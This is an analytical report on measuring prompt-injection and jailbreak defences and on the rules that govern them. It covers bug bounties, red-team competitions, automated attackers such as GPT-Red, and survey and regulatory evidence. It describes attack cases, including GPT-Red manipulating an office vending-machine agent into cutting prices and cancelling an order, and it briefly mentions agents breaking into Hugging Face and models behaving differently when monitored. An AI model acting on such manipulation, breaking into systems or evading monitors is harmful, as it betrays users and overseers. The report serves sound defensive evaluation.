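The public programme for Claude Fable 5 is a recent example of a paid bounty. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular tasks. Anthropic's automated attacker did better, though it had a different goal, which was to complete offensive cybersecurity tasks. It could take up to 400 turns and backtrack whenever the system blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against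 Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

The Gray Swan competition had a prize fund of $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per successful attack, not counting what the organisers paid for the platform and staff. For comparison, a single top reward in Anthropic's bounties for its weapons classifiers was nearly as large as the whole fund. The low cost allowed for breadth, but the organisers had less control over where participants focused their effort. One participant used a single template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

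OpenAI built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, from a language model. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. The paper reports that the training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

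OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. This gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort each side made. The human figure may come from the original competition, where GPT-5.1 was a target only in the second wave and received fewer attempts than most other models.

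GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order a new item and offer it far too cheaply, and cancel another customer's order. This is better evidence of a practical threat than a score on prepared scenarios, though it concerns only one machine.

Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, told MIT Technology Review that it is "extremely persistent" in refining an attack it has discovered (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026). This persistence helps measure how bad a known weakness is, but it does not guarantee that GPT-Red will search for new ones. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers as well.

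### Comparing one round with the next

A second round is informative only if the organisers change one thing at a time. Suppose the office team plants 300 emails in spring and 12 succeed, then plants another 300 in autumn and four succeed. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall at least this large only about 4% of the time. But the team cannot attribute the fall to the detector if the autumn emails came from a less experienced tester, or if the company switched to a new model between rounds.

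Keeping the test identical avoids this problem until the test becomes too easy. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in March and April 2025 in which participants attacked 22 models. The competition led to a benchmark called ART. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because several successive Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. When every model scores that well, the test cannot show whether a new one is stronger than the others.

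Gray Swan has instead turned its newer competition into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues intended each round to have new scenarios and the latest models. This keeps the test difficult, but the attack success rate can rise because the new scenarios are harder for the models, even if the models have improved. Organisers can correct for this by running an older model on the new scenarios.

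Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with 1,130 attacks from a series of red-team exercises, all of which had worked on several models. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

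An automated attacker can complicate such comparisons if it has practised on the older model. Anthropic also uses Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan, in 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. But it had learned these scenarios by attacking earlier models before Anthropic ran it against the newest ones, so part of the improvement may come from Shade's lack of practice on Opus 5.

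Another measure is how long experts need to break a system. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this time differed 40-fold between two models for some kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, gives the times as ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another about six months later. If both models had been equally hard to break and discoveries came at random, there would have been only about a 2% chance of the later one taking at least 42 times as long. The experts still broke every system they tested, but they had probably become more skilled in those six months, so the times may understate how much harder the later model was to break.

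### How findings return to the detector

An exercise improves security only if someone acts on its findings. For its office software, Google collects attacks from its own red-teamers, automated attackers, a reward programme for outside researchers and public reports. It also holds live events where invited researchers attack features before release. Gavish explains that staff reproduce each attack, check that it is not a duplicate, classify it by technique and effect, and assign it to someone to fix. Google uses the resulting catalogue of attacks in its cycle of generating variants and retraining.

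*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar use of automated attacks for OpenAI's browser agent. OpenAI has since added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of its main models. An early version of GPT-Red found a previously unknown class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. The rate was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

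Once a detector has trained on an attack, the same attack is no longer a fair test of it. Suppose the office team retrains its detector on the 12 emails that succeeded in spring and sends the original 300 again. If only one succeeds, the team might report that the detector now stops 99.7% of attacks. But a tester who studies the new detector and writes 300 new emails might again get 12 through. In that case, the team has fixed 11 known weaknesses, which is worth doing, but has not made the assistant harder for that tester to attack.

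Google holds back some of the generated variants for testing, which shows whether a detector has only memorised its training examples. This is a weaker check on unfamiliar attacks, because the test variants come from the same original attacks as the training variants. Holding back whole families of attack, or using attacks found after training finished, gives a harder test. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models, and a developer that trains on them likewise needs a later round to measure its progress.

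Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a model can do much worse against unfamiliar attacks than against familiar ones. OpenAI reports that the model fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. When Anthropic ran the 1,130 competition attacks against it, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, barely better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The competition used indirect injections, so the two tests are not equivalent, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even so, OpenAI's figure alone would lead a reader to expect a much lower failure rate than Anthropic found.

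*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, found that defences which did well on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted to them.

A published detection rate should therefore be read as applying to particular attacks on a particular date. A rate of 99% on an old public collection of attacks may mean only that the developer trained the detector on that collection, as PIGuard's developers had on BIPIA. A lower rate can be a better sign if the attackers knew the detector, could try repeatedly and saw the results. If a developer does not report what the attackers knew and how many attempts they made, a buyer should treat the rate as the most the detector is likely to achieve against a determined attacker.

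### What a clean result proves

Sometimes every attack fails. This does not prove that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, the attackers would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such exercises. So 3/n is the 95% upper bound on that rate.

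Suppose the office team plants 300 emails and all of them fail. The upper bound is 3/300, or 1%, the same rate the team had assumed for an assistant with no detector at all. At 500 planted emails a year, the company could still suffer five thefts. The team would need 1,500 failures in a row to support its assumption that the detector cuts the rate to 0.2%.

The bound depends on the attempts being independent. In Anthropic's browser test, all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with auto mode failed, so the rule gives an upper bound of 0.23%. But the ten attempts at each scenario were probably not independent. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded, in only 11 scenarios. If successes had been independent and equally likely in every scenario, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one. If the attempts at each scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the exercise is closer to 129 independent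 trials, and the bound rises to 2.3%.

Attempts are even less independent when testers learn from one another. If one tester tells the others that an approach looks promising, they may all try versions of it, and if it fails, their hundreds of failures provide little more evidence than one. Suppose ten testers each send the office assistant 30 versions of their own idea. If all versions of an idea fail or succeed together, the team has tested only ten ideas, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. The bound is higher still if the testers copied ideas from each other.

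Participants' learning can also produce sudden runs of success. In the Gray Swan competition, successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. An exercise that ended just before such a discovery would have given a reassuring result that was soon obsolete. Organisers can reduce this problem by having several teams work without contact, and by reporting the number of teams and distinct ideas alongside the number of attempts. Letting people share what they learn is still the better way to find weaknesses, so an organisation may want both kinds of exercise.

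For the Fable 5 bounty, applying 3/n to 100,000 attempts would put the chance of finding a universal jailbreak below 1 in 33,000 per attempt. However, participants averaged 100 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably slight variations of others. Counting hours of work is more cautious. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours means, with 95% confidence, that people like these participants would need at least 333 hours on average to find one. Two people working full time could do that in a month.

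The bound does not cover more skilled attackers, who might need less time. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. The Amazon researchers' bypass, which led to the export controls, came to light the same month. Neither case is known to have involved a universal jailbreak, so the bounty's result may still stand. But the bounty covered only what its participants tried, and people with other methods and goals began work as soon as the model was public.

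## Surveys and official rules: what organisations do and what they must do

Published risk reports and red-team exercises come mostly from a few large AI developers. Far more organisations only use AI systems, and the evidence about their practices comes largely from workshops and questionnaires. Legislators have begun to require monitoring, regular assessment and incident reports, but many of these duties have not taken effect yet.

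### What practitioners told NIST

In April and May 2025, CAISI, part of NIST, held three online workshops on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The first two brought together 33 federal staff and 26 outside specialists, and the third had 157 attendees, including researchers, AI companies and their customers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines notes from the workshops with excerpts from 87 papers. NIST published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4.

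The report sorts monitoring into six kinds. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays reliable. Human-factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, compliance monitoring covers laws and policies, and large-scale monitoring covers wider effects on society. Security monitoring looks for attacks, misuse and the weaknesses that allow them.

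Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop comments. The only difficulty Rao and colleagues list under security alone is that a model may behave differently when monitored. This concerns a deceptive model more than an outside attacker. Most of the problems a security team would recognise are in other parts of the report, because they affect several kinds of monitoring.

One of them is fragmented logging, which the report lists under operations. An AI system may run on many servers and call many services, each with its own records. Agents make this harder because communication delays prevent anyone from recording all their states at the same moment. Hugging Face faced this problem in July 2026, when the traces of one break-in were spread over several systems. A shared session identifier can link records within one company, but linking them to a supplier's records requires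 the supplier to use the same identifier. Some activity leaves no company record because employees use AI services through their personal accounts.

Attendees also wanted to know how to share incidents across the industry. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software flaw, or what to do after detecting an anomaly. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and attendees complained that monitoring for incidents depends too much on news coverage. Companies have little to gain from publishing their own incidents, and their logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share without consent. Without shared data, a company must estimate the base rate of attacks from its own experience alone, and it needs that rate to calculate a detector's precision.

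How often to monitor is still an open question. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether to run new evaluations on a fixed schedule or after particular events, and when to stop evaluating an old model. Rao and colleagues record these questions without answering them, although an organisation can work out the interval between assessments from the chance that each one finds a weakness.

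A qualitative study like this is good at finding problems. If the attendees were a random sample, a problem that affects only 1% of practitioners would have about an 89% chance of affecting at least one of the 216 people counted in the three attendance figures (the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250). But the study cannot show how common a problem is, because a problem that affects 1% of companies and one that affects 90% can each produce a single quotation.

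The attendees were also far from a random sample. In the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 said they represented companies that deploy or distribute AI systems; some chose more than one role. The organisers worked from notes, and two reviewers assigned each comment to a category. The small number of comments about security could therefore reflect who came and what the moderators asked. The workshops also took place more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether logging or incident sharing has improved since.

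### How many organisations assess their AI tools

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before putting them to use, up from 37% a year earlier.

The survey ran from 25 August to 1 October 2025. The World Economic Forum received 873 responses and kept 804, from 92 countries, after checking participants' qualifications. Of these, 316 came from heads of information security, 105 from chief executives and 123 from other senior executives. The remaining third included academics, public officials and people from civil society. The Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consulting company that sells security services and so benefits when companies worry about AI security.

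According to the World Economic Forum, the 64% is made up of 40% of organisations that review their AI tools periodically before deploying them and 24% that assess them only once. The phrase "periodically before deploying" is ambiguous. A company might recheck each tool every quarter, or it might only run through the same checklist whenever it buys a new one, in which case it would not notice a weakness introduced by a supplier's update.

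The question also does not cover detection, so a company could truthfully answer yes and never look for attacks on a tool it is using. The Forum also found that 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, for example to detect phishing or unusual behaviour by users. Using AI to protect computers and staff is different from protecting an AI assistant against planted instructions.

The comparison with the previous year needs some caution. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 qualified participants. If both samples were random, chance would rarely change the result by more than about six percentage points, so chance could not explain a rise of 27 points. A change in who answered could explain part of it. If 80% of large organisations and 30% of small ones had a process, large organisations would have to go from 14% of the sample to 68% to produce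 the whole rise. A shift that big is unlikely, so some of the increase is probably real, at least in what organisations report about themselves.

### Why self-reports can overstate practice

People who care about security are more likely to complete a security questionnaire, which raises the share of favourable answers even if nobody exaggerates. Some respondents may also exaggerate to make their employer look careful. Others answer in good faith from the written policy. The head of information security may know that the policy requires an assessment, but not that the sales department started using an AI tool last month without one.

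Modest overstatement can change the result considerably. If every organisation with a working process says yes, and 30% of those without one also say yes, a reported 64% corresponds to a true figure of about 49%. The same correction reduces the previous year's 37% to 10%. Constant overstatement would therefore make practice look better in both years but hide some of the improvement. If respondents now exaggerate more because AI security has become a concern for company boards, the improvement could instead be smaller than it looks.

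Even an honest and well-informed company can be wrong about its own safeguards. During the months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors, an Anthropic executive could have sincerely reported in a questionnaire that the filters were in use.

The word "process" also covers very different amounts of work. One organisation may ask the supplier to fill in a form, while another may pay red-teamers to attack the tool for two weeks. A more informative survey would ask for the date of the latest assessment, how many weaknesses it found and how many of them staff had fixed. Researchers could then visit a small random sample of respondents, choose ten AI tools at each and ask to see the records. If only half of the claimed assessments had a record, the researchers could correct the whole survey's results.

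### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, places most of its security duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for, although an attacker cares more about what they can access. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services. An office assistant probably becomes high-risk if the company has it rank job applicants, but not just because it can read mail and send messages.

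Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life, with "regular systematic review and updating". Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires the provider to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Its list also includes inputs designed to make a model err, which a regulator could reasonably interpret as covering prompt injection, though the article does not name it. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months, which is long enough to investigate an attack that went unnoticed for three weeks.

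Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from customers. This post-market monitoring is meant to check that the system still complies with the Act, so a provider could use it to look for attacks or for errors that involve no attacker. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents.

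Among developers of general-purpose models, the Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

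### What changed in July 2026

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are still being prepared.

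The law firm says the postponement applies only to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 9 and 15 but not Article 55. The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 apply. They are in Chapter IX, so on this reading they kept their original date. But they concern high-risk systems, and the requirements that post-market monitoring is supposed to check are in the postponed chapter, so a provider would have little to check its system against before December 2027. The timetable for official guidance also suggests a later start. The European Union's *Chapter IX*, as amended, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

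Some systems may escape the duties for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's account, explains that the amendments clarify who benefits from this exception. The exception could leave old and vulnerable systems outside the rules, because a system can become more exposed to attack without any change in its design, for instance when attackers invent a new technique.

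### American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both focus on large developers of frontier models, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. A company that only uses an AI assistant has no duties under either law. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

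The table compares the main duties in the European rules and the two state laws that cover detection, assessment and reporting together. The reporting deadlines are the longest each text allows for the kind of incident named.

| Rule | Detection | Regular assessment | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Measures to detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate; event logs; post-market monitoring | Risk management throughout the system's life | Serious incidents within 15 days, a death within 10, serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 |
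| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that run it | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | Serious incidents without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Monitoring of risks after release | Reviews of the developer's safety framework, updated reports on its models | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
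| California, SB 53 | Published methods for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Reviews of the framework, summaries of risks from internal use of models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework that covers cybersecurity | Reviews of the framework | 72 hours |

None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 5% of attacks and one that catches 95% could both count as detection measures. The AI Act leaves such details to technical standards, and the state laws require developers to describe their own methods. This gives developers room to improve their methods as attacks change, but a regulator would have to judge case by case whether a weak detector breaks the law.

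### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

The definitions of an incident exclude most attacks that a security team sees. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The European code treats such a theft as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a first report within five days. A developer could therefore have to report a theft to the EU but not to California.

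In most cases, none of the rules in the table would cover the planted email that makes an office assistant forward a mailbox. If the mailbox contained personal data, the company might still have to notify the authorities under data protection law, usually within 72 hours in the European Union. That report would describe the lost data but might not explain how the attacker manipulated the assistant, in which case other companies using the same assistant would learn little from it.

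The deadlines generally run from the moment a company learns of an incident or establishes that one occurred, so an attack that it never notices doesn't trigger them. OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in at Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. A 72-hour deadline starting then would have ended on 23 July, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, within both deadlines. A stricter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, which needed OpenAI to understand its own alerts sooner.

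This arrangement could discourage detection, since a company that looks harder for attacks finds more to report. The AI Act reduces the incentive not to look by requiring post-market monitoring as well as reports. A law that required only reports would depend on companies having other reasons to look.

### Voluntary standards

Organisations outside these laws can adopt a standard, and customers can demand one in a contract. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, which covers who is responsible, how the organisation assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. An outside body can certify that an organisation follows the standard. The certificate covers procedures and does not measure how well the organisation's detectors work.

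A certificate also does not prove compliance with European law. Rao and colleagues cite research that found ISO standards and the AI Act define "AI system" differently. A company's certified procedures could therefore leave out a system that the Act covers.

The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as EN 304 223, based on a British government code of practice. The standard requires the organisation operating a system to log what the system and its users do, and recommends analysing the logs for security breaches and unexpected behaviour. It also calls for a threat analysis, reviewed regularly and whenever settings change.

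NIST's guidance is less settled. Megas and colleagues published a draft titled "Cyber AI Profile" in December 2025. According to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, an order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. By mid-November 2026, NIST had changed the name on the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, but not in the draft. The page listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not yet posted the next draft there, which it had planned for 2026.

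The contents may change too. NIST discussed the draft with government, industry and researchers in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes, including worries about the profile's stability over time and a request for consistent terms. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. It is also revising its taxonomy of attacks to focus on agents and invites comments on that draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

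The profile is voluntary. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that it could still become the benchmark regulators and courts use to decide whether a company took reasonable care. A company that suffered an attack might then have to explain why it ignored the guidance. This is a lawyer's prediction about a draft, and no court decision supports it yet.

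### Fixed intervals and "regular" reviews

Some of these texts name an interval, and others leave it to the organisation.

| Text | What the organisation repeats | How often |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Review of risk management for high-risk systems | "Regular" |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| EU code of practice | Assessment of the safety framework | At least every 12 months |
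| EU code of practice | Report on the developer's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Review of the safety framework | At least once a year |
| California, SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| New York, RAISE Act | Review of the safety framework | Every year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit | Every year from 2028 |
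| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessments and internal audits | At "planned intervals" |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Review of possible threats | "Regular" |

A fixed interval is easy to enforce, because a regulator needs only two dates to see that a review is late. A duty to review "regularly" is harder to enforce, because an organisation could interpret the word as every month or every three years. But that flexibility can suit both a hiring tool that changes once a year and an agent that gains new tools every week. ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two. The organisation chooses the interval but must keep to its plan, and must also reassess when it makes a significant change.

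Yearly reviews are slow compared with attacks. If each review has a 60% chance of finding a weakness, one that arises at a random time stays open for about 426 days on average. The annual reviews in the state laws mainly cover a developer's written framework, so a developer can comply without testing a particular detector. For day-to-day security, these review schedules are best treated as a minimum.

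Anthropic's policy of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months is more demanding than the annual reviews. But a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, while a legal minimum stays in place until legislators change it, as they did with the European Union's postponement.

### Evidence that the rules are followed, and that they help

It is too early to study compliance with most of these rules. Companies do not yet have to comply with the RAISE Act, the Illinois audit requirements or the AI Act's high-risk duties, and SB 53 has applied for less than a year. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies. This would be a first step towards the shared incident data that attendees at NIST's workshops wanted, though it would cover only the most serious cases.

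Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the European code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is a promise to follow the code. Checking whether a developer keeps that promise requires comparing the promised evaluations and incident reports with what the developer did, and much of that material goes to the European Commission without being made public.

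Some attendees at NIST's workshops were sceptical of companies that check their own compliance. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" Another comment was that many organisations do not monitor whether customers break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model to produce child abuse images. Neither comment included a failure rate, but audits could provide one if auditors were allowed to inspect records and test systems themselves.

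In the Forum's survey, the share of organisations that reported assessing AI tools rose between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, before the Act's high-risk duties applied. Some organisations may have been preparing for the original deadline of August 2026, while others may have been responding to attacks, insurers or customers. If the share keeps rising now that the deadline has moved, the Act was probably not the main reason, but if it falls, the Act may have had an effect before its duties began.

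Counting reported incidents will not show whether the laws reduce attacks. Suppose companies suffer 100 serious attacks a year and report 20 of them. If a new law halves the number of attacks to 50 and raises the share reported from 20% to 80%, companies will report 40, and attacks will appear to have doubled. A regulator could get a better measure by sending the same kinds of harmless test attack to a random sample of companies each year, with their permission, and recording how many notice and how long they take.
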